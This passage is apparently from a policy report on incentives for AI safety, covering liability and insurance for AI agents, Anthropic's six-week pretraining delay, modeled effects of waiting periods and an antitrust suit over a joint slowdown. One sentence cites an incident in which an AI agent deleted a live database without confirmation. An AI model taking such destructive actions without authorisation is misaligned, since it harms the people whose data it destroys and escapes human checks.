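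California had an opportunity to test what happens when incentives change. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators dropped liability provisions before passing SB 53, which they weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, and thinks regulation is needed as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone isn't enough. Under a reasonable-care rule, a careful company doesn't pay for other people's losses, but the incentive to be careful can still be strong. Suppose a court would treat the best level of spending in the example, $30 million, as reasonable care. A company that spent this much would bear only its own fifth of the remaining $10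 million expected loss, for a total expected cost of $32 million. A company that spent less would be liable for the whole loss, and its total expected cost would be more than $40 million.

The rule works best for precautions that courts already know about. After the PocketOS deletion, a judge could reasonably ask why a company let an agent delete a live database without confirmation. But a judge is unlikely to blame a company for not using a monitor that hasn't been invented yet. Liability is therefore likely to increase the use of known safeguards more than research into new ones.

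Insurance could turn a remote legal risk into a yearly bill that managers see. In a hypothetical case, an insurer expects $50,000 of claims a year from an agent that can delete data freely, and $10,000 if a person must confirm each deletion. If premiums follow expected claims, adding the confirmation step saves $40,000 a year. The engineer who adds it can point to the saving, which solves the problem that nobody gets credit for preventing a failure.

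The effect reverses if the insurer can't see what precautions its customers take. Charging everyone $30,000 would remove the reward for confirmation, and customers would have less reason to be careful because the insurer pays for their failures. So insurers have a motive to make tests, logs and limits on what an agent can do a condition of cover.

AI agents are hard to insure for two further reasons. Rare failures take thousands of runs to measure, though an insurer with many customers can pool their records to get more data than any one company has. Many agents also run on the same few models, so one flaw could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. An insurer might respond by limiting what it pays for AI losses or excluding them. An exclusion leaves the risk with the company, which still has a reason to check its agents, but people harmed by a company that goes bankrupt may get nothing.

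Insurance can't replace liability. If a company isn't liable for harm to its customers' customers, its insurer has no claims to pay for that harm and no reason to ask about their safety. To test whether insurance improves reliability, researchers could compare the failures of insured and uninsured AI agents, while accounting for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to buy insurance.

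### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

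The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the rest of Anthropic's research would continue during the delay. Researchers would still have their existing models and chips, so they would lose very little time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

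That estimate measures only how much later the capabilities arrive, not what Anthropic does with the time. If better security prevents the theft of a model, or the alignment work catches a serious flaw before training begins, the delay could be very valuable even if capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The estimate also leaves out any influence on legislators or other companies.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how a waiting period would affect the arrival of superintelligence.

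| Measure | Modeled delay | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
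| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

A 14-day wait has a larger effect than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model. The effect is still limited, since researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modeling, so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation.

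The delay is hard to explain if companies do only what the law or their customers demand. Amodei's explanation is that they also compete for staff. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". If he is right, competition for staff can reward safety even when competition for customers doesn't. But the evidence is the word of an executive with a stake in the answer, and Mowshowitz points out that applicants may praise a practice partly because they want the job.

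Investors didn't punish the company either. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading can't show how investors would react to a longer delay.

Anthropic may have given up less than it seems. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter noted that, according to the essay, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That move would more clearly increase the supply of safety work than the delay would. Anthropic could settle much of the question by repeating its July measurement of safety's share of research computing power for the weeks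 of the delay and publishing the result.

### An antitrust suit over slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. In Gan's race model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common limit, which supports their reasoning.

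On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would give paying customers less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

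The plaintiffs object to an agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the complaint also cites the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination.

The suit gives companies a reason not to coordinate even if they win, because they have to pay lawyers and their executives and employees now know that public support for a joint slowdown can be cited in a complaint. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting on safety.

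The law therefore makes it safest for companies to act alone, although each then risks losing ground to its rivals. Anthropic can carry out all the measures it announced in November without any other company's agreement, including delaying its training, holding back its models for 14 days and admitting outside evaluators.
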